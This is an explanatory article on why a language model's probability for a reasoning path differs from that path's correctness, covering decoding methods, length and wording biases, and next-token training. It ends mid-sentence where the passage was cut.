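# Likelihood and correctness of reasoning paths in autoregressive language models

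## What does a language model's probability for a reasoning path measure?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they do this one small piece at a time, based on everything written so far. When a problem takes several steps, such a model usually writes out some working before it answers. This text between the question and the final answer is called a reasoning path. The model's probability for a path measures how likely the model is to write that path after the question, which is different from the chance that the solution is right.

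Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, give a handy example. Henry cycles 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? Google's PaLM-540B model wrote several solutions, two of which come down to this:

- 60 − 20 = 40, so the answer is 40.
- The second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 45, and 45 − 20 = 25, so the answer is 25.

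The answer is 25. The subtraction in the first solution is fine, though. It just leaves out the last 15 miles.

A model can assign a probability to either solution, whoever wrote it. Researchers usually let the model generate text, but *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) fixes a response in advance and computes the probability each model assigns to it.

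### From tokens to a whole path

Models read and write tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. At each position the model outputs a next-token distribution: one probability for every token in its vocabulary, all adding up to 1. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of a longer text, as Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, explain. Write x for the question, r for the path, a for the answer, and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of r and a in order. Then

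p(r, a | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This product is the path likelihood. The rule is exact for any joint probability, so the approximation is in the factors, which a neural network computes.

Suppose the model is about to write "60 − 15 = 45", and suppose each number and sign is one token. With invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Natural logarithm |
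|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| − | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| 15 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| = | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 45 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Whole line | 0.137 (product) | −1.99 (sum) |

So if the model wrote a thousand random continuations from this point, about 137 of them would start with exactly these five tokens.

The wrong solution branches off at the third token, where it has "20". If the model gives "20" a probability of 0.5 there, and the next two tokens again get 0.9 and 0.95, the line "60 − 20 = 40" has a probability of 0.171, which is higher than that of the correct line. The 0.95 for "40" is reasonable, because 60 − 20 is 40. Each factor measures how likely one token is given the text before it, including any mistake in that text.

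The product of many numbers below 1 quickly becomes very small, so people work with log-probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and a sum closer to zero means a more probable text. A 200-token solution whose tokens are on average as probable as the five above has a log-probability of about −80 and a path likelihood of about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. The likelihood is this small because there are so many ways to write 200 tokens, and it should not be read as the chance that the solution is right.

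Adding a sentence can therefore never raise a path's likelihood, so ranking by likelihood favours short texts. Length normalisation is the standard correction. Wang and colleagues exponentiate the average log-probability per token, which gives 0.67 for both the five tokens above and the 200-token solution. This length-normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it allows comparisons between texts of different lengths. But the values are scores rather than probabilities, because they don't sum to 1 over all possible paths.

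### What the number estimates

The factors come from training on existing text. At each position in that text, the training procedure computes a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.92 if that probability was 0.4, and 0.05 if it was 0.95. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, which is the cross-entropy. Minimizing this average is the same as maximizing the probability of the training text. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context in the text. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a wrong solution in the training data affects the parameters in the same way as a right one.

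A language model's probability for a reasoning path is an estimate of how likely the path's text is to follow the prompt. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a distribution that weights strings by their probability of occurring in a particular language.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to distinguish a language model's probability from others that are easily confused with it. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model of text should give "heads" a probability equal to its share in what people write about such tosses, which could be higher than 60 percent if writers tend to pick heads. A forecaster who wants to be right as often as possible should predict heads every time, with probability 1, even though the coin's own probability of heads is still 0.6. The model's probability would match the coin's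 only if the training text consisted of faithful reports of tosses, in the proportions in which they happened. Real text doesn't report things in proportion to how often they occur. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, for instance, so a model of their writing can overestimate how common green ones are.

Henry's bike ride involves no chance, so "the probability that the answer is right" has to refer to a collection of answers. A model is calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other probability. The likelihood of a long path can't be calibrated in this sense, because equivalent wordings of the same step, such as "His second stop was at mile 45" and "He stopped again at mile 45", split the probability between them. To get a number that could be calibrated, we have to add up the likelihoods of all the paths that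 end in 25, which gives the answer probability.

Likelihood and correctness may still correlate in practice. It is reasonable to expect this because most of the text that models train on is correct, which should make correct continuations more probable. Zenn and Geiping (2026) start from this intuition in *When are likely answers right?* but consider it too simple. The definition of path likelihood doesn't settle whether the two correlate, so the question has to be answered by measurement.

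### How probabilities become text

A decoding method produces text by picking tokens from a model's next-token distributions. Xiao and Zhu describe decoding as a search for the most probable path, also called the mode. Checking every path is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ texts of just five tokens, so practical methods approximate the search.

After writing "60 −", the model might assign a probability of 0.5 to "20" as the next token, 0.4 to "15" and 0.1 to "10".

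Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so here it writes "20" every time. PaLM produced the solution ending in 40 by greedy decoding and the one ending in 25 by sampling. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable path, because the second most probable token at one step may lead to much more probable text later.

Beam search guards against this by keeping several partial texts at each step. With a beam width of two, it would keep both "60 − 20" and "60 − 15", extend each with every possible token, and again keep the two most probable results. A width of one is greedy decoding, and with no limit on the width, the search finds the mode.

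Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the model continues with "15" in four runs out of ten. The temperature T controls how random the draw is. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. At T = 0.5 the three tokens get 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At T = 2 they get 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Both methods choose one token at a time, without evaluating the path as a whole.

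Two common variants remove unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, either k = 2 or p = 0.9 removes "10" and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.56 and 0.44.

### What "correct" can mean

The final answer is the easiest thing to check because a script can compare thousands of answers with an answer key.

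A valid path is a stricter requirement than a correct answer, because every step has to be correct and support the next one. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built on model solutions to hard mathematics problems, counts a response as correct only if human graders approve every step. A model can reach the right answer through an invalid path. For example, it might write, "Half of 60 is 30, the two distances differ by 5, and 30 − 5 = 25." The arithmetic is right and the answer matches the key, but the reasoning makes no sense. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) note that their own method has this weakness because it labels solutions as right or wrong by their final answer alone.

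A reasoning path becomes a rationale when someone offers it to a reader as the reason for the answer, and the rationale is faithful if it reports what in fact produced that answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a case where the written reasoning visibly differs from what produced the answer. In the problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers planted an addition error (3 + 4 = 6) in the reasoning of a model labelled R1-32B and masked the question. The reasoning continued from the error to 10 eggs and $20. The model then wrote a new calculation with 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct answer, $18. It would be a mistake to take the reasoning as the explanation of the $18, since it leads to $20.

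Most unfaithful rationales wouldn't be this easy to detect. A model could recall the answer to Henry's problem, 25, from its training text and then write a valid derivation that played no part in producing that answer. Checking the steps can't reveal this, so faithfulness is a separate research question.

### Benchmarks and pass@k

Research on this subject often uses four sets of problems. GSM8K, built by Cobbe and colleagues, has 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps each, including the one about Henry's bike ride. MATH500 has 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics. HumanEval has 164 hand-written programming tasks, and a program must pass unit tests, which are small automatic checks of its output. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination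 Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field get only 34 percent of these right, even with more than half an hour of web access on average. Many researchers use only GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions.

Standard scoring on all four benchmarks checks only the final answer, not the reasoning path. This matters most on GPQA, where each question has four options and random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right.

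Sampling produces a different path on every run, so it also makes sense to ask what a model can do in several attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Drawing just k solutions per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

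1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that a random choice of k of the n solutions includes a correct one, and pass@k is its average over all the problems. With ten solutions, two of them correct, and k = 3, it comes to 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The measure takes for granted that something, such as a set of unit tests or an answer key, can pick out the correct solution among the k. A user who has three different answers and no key can't collect that 0.53.

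## Why can the most probable path end in a wrong answer?

A user who has several sampled solutions and no answer key could keep the one with the highest path likelihood. This can give a wrong answer even when the model puts most of its probability on the right answer. It happens because of how token probabilities combine into a path likelihood, so it can affect any model, however good each token's probability is.

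### One path against many

The answer probability is a sum of path likelihoods, because no two paths can occur in the same run:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r, a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Σᵣ means a sum over all possible paths r. The second form comes from applying the chain rule, so each path contributes its own probability times the probability that the model gives answer a after it. Wang, Wei and colleagues treat the path as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that affects the result but isn't what we want to know.

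The duck problem is a good place to see what the sum does. The correct calculation is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18, and anyone who forgets the four eggs for baking gets (16 − 3) × 2 = 26. Suppose a model can begin in two ways, with these invented probabilities:

| First step | Rest of the path | Path likelihood | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "She eats 3, so 13 are left" (0.40) | "13 × 2 = 26" (1) | 0.40 | 26 |
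| B: "She uses 3 + 4 = 7" (0.60) | "16 − 7 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18" (1/3) | 0.20 | 18 |
| B | "(16 − 7) × 2 = 18" (1/3) | 0.20 | 18 |
| B | "16 × 2 = 32, 7 × 2 = 14, and 32 − 14 = 18" (1/3) | 0.20 | 18 |

The most probable path is A, which ends in a wrong answer, but the most probable answer is 18, with a probability of 0.60. Greedy decoding applied to whole steps also gets 18. It selects B because 0.60 is more than 0.40, and all three of B's equally probable continuations lead to 18.

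The same probabilities can also apply to a problem about Henry's bike ride, where the stops are 25 miles apart. Step A is "The second stop is at mile 45" and leads to the correct answer, 25. Step B is "60 − 20 = 40", and its three continuations all give wrong answers. One answers 40, another halves it to get 20, and the last adds 15 to get 55. Greedy decoding again takes B, which now leads to a wrong answer, while the most probable path goes through A and is right.

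The most probable answer is right in both problems, but it can be wrong in others. Suppose the duck problem said that the four eggs for baking came from a shop. The right answer would then be $26. A model that failed to account for this detail could still assign the probabilities in the table, and its most probable answer would then be wrong.

| Problem | Right answer | Most probable path | Greedy decoding | Most probable answer |
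|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks | 18 | 26, wrong | 18, right | 18, right |
| Bike ride | 25 | 25, right | 40, 20 or 55, wrong | 25, right |
| Ducks, with eggs from a shop | 26 | 26, right | 18, wrong | 18, wrong |

The tree has the same probabilities in every row, so we can't choose a rule from the probabilities alone. The right choice also depends on which paths are correct and how often the incorrect ones agree with each other. Wang, Wei and colleagues hypothesise that correct paths, even when they vary, agree on their answer more often than incorrect ones do. If so, the first two rows are more typical than the third, and majority voting among samples is a sensible way to estimate answer probabilities. But this is an empirical claim, and it has exceptions.

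Real models spread their probability over far more than four paths. *PiCSAR* (Leang, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that the correct solutions Qwen3-32B wrote for MATH500 had an average log-probability of about −62 (a likelihood of around 10⁻²⁷), not counting the final answer. A path could be a million times more probable than this and still have a negligible share of the total, so we could infer very little from its answer about where the rest of the probability lies.

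Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, use this point to criticise methods that favour texts that are probable as a whole, such as sampling from the power distribution. These methods make different derivations of the same answer compete, although each is evidence for that answer. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) gives a similar example from programming, where a model may arrive at an ordinary program after odd reasoning. The oddness of one route shouldn't lower our estimate of how likely the model is to produce that program.

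The sum requires deciding which outputs count as the same answer. This is easy for a number such as 18, but two programs can implement the same algorithm with different variable names and helper functions. Arzhantsev and colleagues point out that counting exact strings would then divide the support for a single solution.

### Choosing one step at a time

Greedy decoding maximises each factor of the path likelihood in turn. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this doesn't maximise the product. In the bike problem, "60 − 20 = 40" has a probability of 0.60 only because three different paths share it. After taking that step, greedy decoding can't reach a path with a probability above 0.20, although one with 0.40 was available.

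Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, construct a similar case from two-token texts. The text "ab" has a probability of 0.40, and "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. (They leave the remaining 0.10 unassigned.) Among these texts, "b" is more probable than "a" as the first token, at 0.50 against 0.40, but the most probable text starts with "a". Karan and Du link this to pivotal tokens, which are single tokens that strongly influence whether the finished output is correct. They argue that reasoning benefits from favouring tokens with a few highly probable continuations over tokens with many improbable ones. This would help in the bike problem but lead to $26 in the original duck problem, so the argument needs evidence that real problems are more like the bike problem.

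*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) is the best-known study of what greedy decoding misses. A chain of thought is a written reasoning path. Wang and Zhou worked mostly with base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. They gave the models questions with no worked examples and no request to show steps. For each question, they took the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily, which produced ten paths, including the ordinary greedy one.

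In one of the questions, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, except that every second glass costs 60 percent of that price. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large immediately answered "$60.00". Several other first tokens also led to 60. The tenth most probable first token led to a correct worked solution: 16 glasses at full price cost $80, the discount on eight of them is $16, and so Kylar pays $64. In another example, greedy decoding produced the claim that Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year, while the fourth most probable first token led to "1964, an even year". Wang and Zhou suggest that the models tend to answer at once because they were trained mostly on simpler questions.

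Most of the paths for the glasses problem end in 60, so counting answers wouldn't have found the right one. Wang and Zhou looked instead at how decisively the model chose the tokens of the final answer. For each answer token, they took the probability of the most probable token and subtracted that of the runner-up. The average of these differences is the margin:

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ [p(most probable token at t) − p(second most probable token at t)]

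where t runs over the n tokens of the answer. For the answer "60", it averages the differences at "6" and at "0". The margin was 0.994 for the path ending in $64 and no more than 0.058 for the paths ending in 60. Wang and Zhou also checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand, and in 88 of them the path with the largest margin contained written reasoning.

The results below compare several ways to choose among the ten paths, using PaLM-2 Large. The year parity task is to decide whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year, so guessing is right about half the time.

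| Method | GSM8K, first 100 questions | Year parity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% | 57% |
| Highest path likelihood of ten | 37% | 55% |
| Highest length-normalised likelihood of ten | 51% | 57% |
| Largest margin of ten | 72% | 95% |

With only 100 questions, the gap between 37 and 44 percent could be chance. The gap between 37 and 72 percent is much too large to be chance, and both figures come from the same ten paths per question. The right path was often among the ten, but ranking by likelihood put another one first.

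On the full GSM8K test set, choosing paths by margin raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8 to 63.2 percent, and that of Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, from 9.9 to 25.1 percent. Beam search with a width of ten lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 9.9 to 6.7 percent.

These gains are partly specific to the set-up. When Wang and Zhou added an instruction to reason step by step, PaLM-2 Large got 75.1 percent with a single path, more than it had got with the ten paths and no instruction. Mistral-7B gained less from the instruction, reaching only 17.5 percent. For PaLM-2 Large, then, much of the shortfall under greedy decoding came from answering without writing out any working. Later models trained to reason at length before answering write out their working by default, so they largely avoid this failure.

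The method also found fewer correct paths on harder tasks, because a better choice of first token can't recover a solution that the model hardly ever generates. PaLM-2 Large could usually produce a correct path when the solution took one or two steps, but began to struggle at three or more. On the hardest arithmetic expressions in the study, greedy decoding scored 0 percent and the margin method 16 percent.

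A large margin doesn't prove that an answer is correct either. It shows that the answer follows easily from the preceding text, which can happen even when that text contains a mistake. In the example of Henry's ride, the model gave the wrong answer, "40", a probability of 0.95 after "60 − 20 =".

In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, again without a reasoning prompt. The model scored 17.9 percent on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 36.3 percent with Wang and Zhou's method. They also found that the most probable first tokens often lead to the same mistake. One question asked what the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite Rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War are instances of. The three most probable first tokens all led to "diplomatic initiatives", and the correct answer, "historical wars", appeared only with the eighth.

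Luo and colleagues therefore spread their attempts over the ranking, taking the first, second, third, fifth and eighth tokens and so on. Their full method, which includes other changes, reached 41.7 percent with Llama-3.1-8B but did worse than Wang and Zhou's on two other models. It can also go back to an earlier point in a path when the probability of a token falls below 0.2. On a set of reading questions, this happened 28 percent of the time with Gemma-7B, and in 36.5 percent of those cases the new branch corrected a wrong greedy answer. Errors in the middle of a path can therefore sometimes be corrected, but the overall score rose by only about two points.

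### Length

In the glasses problem, the guess "$60.00" takes a handful of tokens and the correct solution takes dozens, so the guess has a large advantage in path likelihood. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but introduces other biases.

Take two solutions to the same problem, again with invented numbers:

| | Tokens | Average log-probability | Sum | Length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
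| Short solution | 100 | −0.25 | −25 | 0.78 |
| Long solution | 200 | −0.20 | −40 | 0.82 |

The short solution has a path likelihood over three million times higher than the long one's (e¹⁵ ≈ 3.3 million), but the long solution has the higher length-normalised likelihood. Neither ranking depends on which solution is correct.

Padding a solution with predictable tokens also raises its average. If the short solution begins by restating the question in 50 tokens at −0.05 each, its average rises from −0.25 to about −0.18. It would then score higher than the long solution on both measures, even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

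*Under the Influence* (2026) describes averaging log-probabilities over tokens, instead of summing them, as a shift from one bias to another. The study tests models' grammar by comparing the probabilities they assign to two similar sentences. Summing favours the shorter sentence, while averaging makes the result depend on how the text splits into tokens. For the models in the study, "himself" is two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns are one each, which affects scores for reasons unrelated to grammar. In another test, the grammatical sentence contains an extra word, and averaging lets a model pass when it should have failed.

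The same thing happens with reasoning paths. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems from four large models. They used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to compute the average log-probability of every solution, and kept the five with the highest averages for each problem. People select training data this way because they assume that solutions with a high average suit the model. The selected solutions were those with more tokens per step.

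The first token of a step is hard to predict because a solution can go in many directions at that point. This lowers the average log-probability of a short step more than that of a long one. In one example, the step "But again, only some cases are covered" has eight tokens. The first two have log-probabilities of −6.69 and −4.38, and the step averages −2.15. Another step also starts with "But again", at a similar −5.48 and −3.56, but it continues for 67 tokens, many of them predictable, and averages −0.41.

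When Wang, Miao and colleagues left the first token of each step out of the average, they selected better solutions. Models trained on these solutions were about 6 percent more accurate on average than models trained on the choices of the best earlier method, so the bias had been lowering accuracy.

There may be no general rule on whether to normalise for length. Leang and colleagues scored solutions by adding a term for the reasoning to a term for the answer, with and without normalising the reasoning term for length. The normalised version did better in 20 of 40 combinations of model, benchmark and number of samples.

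A preference for short paths can also improve accuracy. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares solutions of different lengths to the same question, written by models that reason at length. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the shortest solution instead of a random one raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the benchmarks. When selecting solutions from such models by likelihood works, it may work partly because of a bias towards short texts, the same bias that put "$60.00" ahead of a correct calculation.

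### Wording

Two solutions of equal length can still differ greatly in likelihood because of how they are phrased. The token that makes a solution right or wrong often affects the likelihood much less than the phrasing does.

Suppose a solution needs the product 47 × 86, which is 4042, and the model has written "40". The model gives the correct next digit, 4, a probability of 0.5, and the digit 3 a probability of 0.25. Writing 4032 instead of 4042 then lowers the path's log-probability by only 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The mistake need not lower it any further, because the model can continue from 4032 as easily as from 4042.

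Now suppose that the correct solution opens three of its sentences in an unusual way, and each opening has a log-probability 4 lower than the usual one. This lowers the solution's log-probability by 12, so the wrong solution in ordinary wording is about 80,000 times more probable than the correct one. These numbers are illustrative but realistic in size. In two examples from Wang, Miao and colleagues, "Wait" at the start of a step has log-probabilities of −6.32 and −6.68.

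The probabilities of single sentences can differ by nearly as much. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examines multiple-choice tests that take the option with the highest log-probability as the model's choice. "Talc is softer than diamonds" had a log-probability of −18.5, and "Diamond is harder than talc" had one of −10.5. They state the same fact, but the second is about 3,000 times more probable. When the study scored each option by its most probable paraphrase, some wrong choices were corrected, but some right ones became wrong. Length doesn't fully explain the new errors, because in a quarter of the English ones the chosen option was at least as long as the most probable wording of the correct one.

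Leang and colleagues measured how much of a solution's log-probability comes from its reasoning and how much from its final answer. These are the averages for Qwen3-32B on MATH500:

| Part of the solution | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −61.9 | −95.9 |
| Final answer, given the reasoning | −0.4 | −1.8 |

The reasoning contributes at least 50 times as much as the answer to a path's likelihood. Leang and colleagues conclude that the length and wording of the reasoning obscure any information in the answer's probability. They compute the answer's probability separately, after an instruction to state the final answer, and add it to that of the reasoning, but this mostly affects the choice between solutions whose reasoning is about equally probable.

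The table also shows that the probability of the reasoning is much higher for correct solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B, it even predicted correctness better than the answer term did. But these averages combine many problems, and harder problems may lead to longer and less predictable solutions. Differences in difficulty don't help a user choose between solutions to the same problem. Among responses to the same prompt, Zenn and Geiping found that correlations between likelihood and correctness centred on zero for most benchmarks.

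Wang and Zhou's margin avoids the problem of wording by excluding the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. Another method adds up the likelihoods of paths that reach the same answer. If a correct derivation has a thousand phrasings, each may be less probable than a wrong solution in standard wording, but the sum includes all of them.

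## Why does next-token training not make correct paths the most probable?

The examples above used invented token probabilities. A real model learns its probabilities by minimising cross-entropy, the average loss on its training text. This makes the model better at predicting text, but it makes correct solutions more probable only where better prediction requires it.

### What a perfect fit would achieve

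Suppose the duck problem occurs 100 times in the training text, 70 times with a solution that ends in $18 and 30 times with one that ends in $26. For simplicity, treat each solution as a single token. If the model gives the right solution a probability of q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability of the right solution, q | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
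| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest at q = 0.70, the share of right solutions in the text. A model with q = 0.99 would be far more useful, but its loss is more than twice as high, and further training on this text would pull q back towards 0.70. A model that fits the text perfectly therefore writes the wrong solution in 30 percent of its samples.

This holds for solutions of any length. If p is the distribution of the text and q is now the model's whole distribution, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

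H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over texts drawn from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's distribution q equals the text's distribution p.

In the example, the most probable solution is still correct, because 70 is more than 30. So errors in the training text don't by themselves make a wrong path the most probable. The most probable path would be correct for every question if the most common continuation of every question were correct and the model matched the text exactly. For likelihood to separate correct from incorrect solutions completely, every correct solution would also have to be more common than every incorrect one.

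Next-token training fits a model to the distribution of its training text, where some mistakes are more common than the correct answer. Even if 70 of 100 solutions to a problem are correct, they may be split among ten wordings with seven copies each. If the 30 wrong solutions all share one wording, that wording is the most probable. Many of the questions people ask also never occur in the training text, so the model has to generalise from other text, and it can do this badly.

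Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, give a formula for what is missing. We would like to sample the next step of a solution on the condition that it is correct. By Bayes' rule,

p(step | question, earlier steps, correct) ∝ p(step | question, earlier steps) × p(correct | question, all steps so far)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Next-token training estimates only the first factor. In one example, Khalifa and colleagues gave the open model LLaMA-13B a GSM8K question and a correct start to the solution. Several wrong next steps had a much higher average token probability than the right one.

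They then trained a second model to estimate the second factor by scoring the correctness of steps. On MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems, LLaMA-7B got 57.9 percent right when candidate steps were chosen by the language model's probability alone, and 84.9 percent when the correctness score was added. The gain on GSM8K was much smaller, from 12.5 to 16.2 percent, so estimating the second factor helps only to the extent that the estimate is accurate and the candidates include a correct step.

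### A few decisive tokens among many

The loss counts every token equally, but a solution's correctness may depend on only a few of them. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) points to the common observation that the preceding text almost determines most tokens, while a few are hard to predict.

Suppose whether a 200-token solution reaches the right answer depends on one token. Raising the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the total loss by 0.59 and nearly doubles the chance of a correct answer. Raising the probability of each of the other 199 tokens by 1 percent lowers the loss by 1.98, over three times as much, but doesn't affect the chance of a correct answer.

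The two improvements don't conflict in principle, since the lowest possible loss requires both. The weighting matters when a model has too few parameters or too little training to learn everything. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) examines a related case, in which whole tasks are rare in the text. The experiment mixed examples of a special task into the training text at controlled rates and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned the task even when it was rare, and the smaller ones didn't. So a small model can get a reasonable loss while lacking a skill that some questions depend on.

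### Training on correct beginnings

During training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the actual text before it, never from its own output. When the model later writes a solution, it has to continue from whatever it has written so far. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show that teacher forcing can also stop a model from learning a task in the first place.

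Their demonstration uses a simple puzzle, the path-star graph. Several separate paths of equal length lead away from a start node. The model sees a shuffled list of all the arrows between nodes, the start, and a goal at the end of one of the paths. It has to write the path from the start to the goal. Here is a small example with three paths:

- Arrows: 6→77, 5→12, 40→8, 31→6, 5→2, 12→40, 19→64, 5→31, 2→19
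- Start: 5
- Goal: 8
- Answer: 5, 12, 40, 8

The puzzle is easy to solve backwards from 8 because there is only one arrow to trace back at each step, first to 40, then to 12, then to the start. But the answer has to begin at the start, where there are three arrows to choose from.

Teacher forcing turns the answer into separate predictions:

| Part of the answer the model sees | Next node | Enough to predict it |
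|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | Tracing the path back from the goal |
| 5, 12 | 40 | Finding the arrow that starts at 12 |
| 5, 12, 40 | 8 | Finding the arrow that starts at 40 |

Every prediction after the first needs only a single lookup, which the model learns quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan name this shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later nodes provide no further training signal for finding the goal.

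That leaves the first node, 12. To predict it, the model has to learn the whole chain of backward lookups at once. One wrong lookup makes the result wrong, so a partly correct method doesn't reduce the loss. If each of five lookups has ten candidate operations, only one of the 100,000 combinations works. Under certain assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed to learn from the first node alone grows exponentially with the length of the path.

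The experiment used 200,000 training puzzles and three models: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three solved the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of the same size and shape, they were right about one time in d, where d is the number of paths, which is the same rate as random guessing.

The researchers also gave the models a wrong first node and let them continue. In nearly all settings, the models followed the wrong path to its end almost every time. In the example, such a model would continue from "5, 31" to 6 and 77 as readily as from "5, 12" to 40 and 8. The likelihoods of the three paths differ mainly in the first node, where the model's preference is no better than chance, so path likelihood doesn't help identify which path reaches the goal.

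Two changes to the training support this explanation. The first made the models write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start. Every prediction then became a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch could solve the puzzles. The second replaced the visible part of the answer with meaningless placeholder tokens, which made the shortcut impossible. On most graphs, the models then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new puzzles, correctly predicting even the difficult first node.

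Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a reasoning model could work backwards in writing before giving its answer. They cite proofs that tasks with many steps become learnable when the training text spells out the intermediate steps first. For example, if the text contained "8 comes from 40, 40 comes from 12", 12 would no longer be hard to predict.

The problem is more likely to arise when the text leaves out the search that produced it. A textbook proof may open with the right substitution and never mention the ones that failed. A model could learn to carry out the rest of such a proof without learning how to find the substitution. This is an extrapolation from a small puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan also extrapolate from it when they conjecture that the same thing happens with stories that open with a conflict and only later give the backstory, which the writer has to plan first.

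### Do errors compound?

A better-known criticism concerns what happens when the model writes. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute it to several researchers, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that n tokens contain no error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 200, the probability of making no errors is about 0.134, so long solutions would usually fail even with a very good next-token predictor.

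The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that there is only one right text, that every token is equally likely to go wrong, and that no error can be repaired. Changing these assumptions makes a big difference:

| Assumption about a 200-token solution | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Any token can ruin it, with probability 0.01 | 13% |
| Any token can ruin it, but the model repairs half of the errors | 37% |
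| Only ten tokens can ruin it, each with probability 0.01 | 90% |

The assumption that only one text is right is false for reasoning, since a correct solution can be worded in many ways. Models can also recover from mistakes, as R1-32B did from the addition error planted in the duck problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a separate program could check the steps and have the model backtrack after a mistake.

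Dependence between errors can also make matters worse, since an early mistake or a growing amount of text to keep track of may make later mistakes more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) includes an effect of this kind in an upper bound on the probability that all d steps of a path are correct:

P(all d steps correct) ≤ exp(−ε₀d − γd²/(2L))

Here ε₀ is a constant error rate per step, as in LeCun's argument. The d² term corresponds to an error rate that rises with path length, at a speed set by γ and the effective context length L.

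The study also measured the number of steps at which models' accuracy dropped to a chosen level. This was 19 to 20 steps for open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 28 for those with 70 to 72 billion. So longer problems were harder for these models. But accuracy here means reaching the correct final state, which can happen even when the path contains a mistake. The study treats it separately from the probability of an error-free path.

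The theory of next-token training gives a more precise answer about length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from a case where errors don't grow. Let r be a score between 0 and 1 for a finished text, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Then

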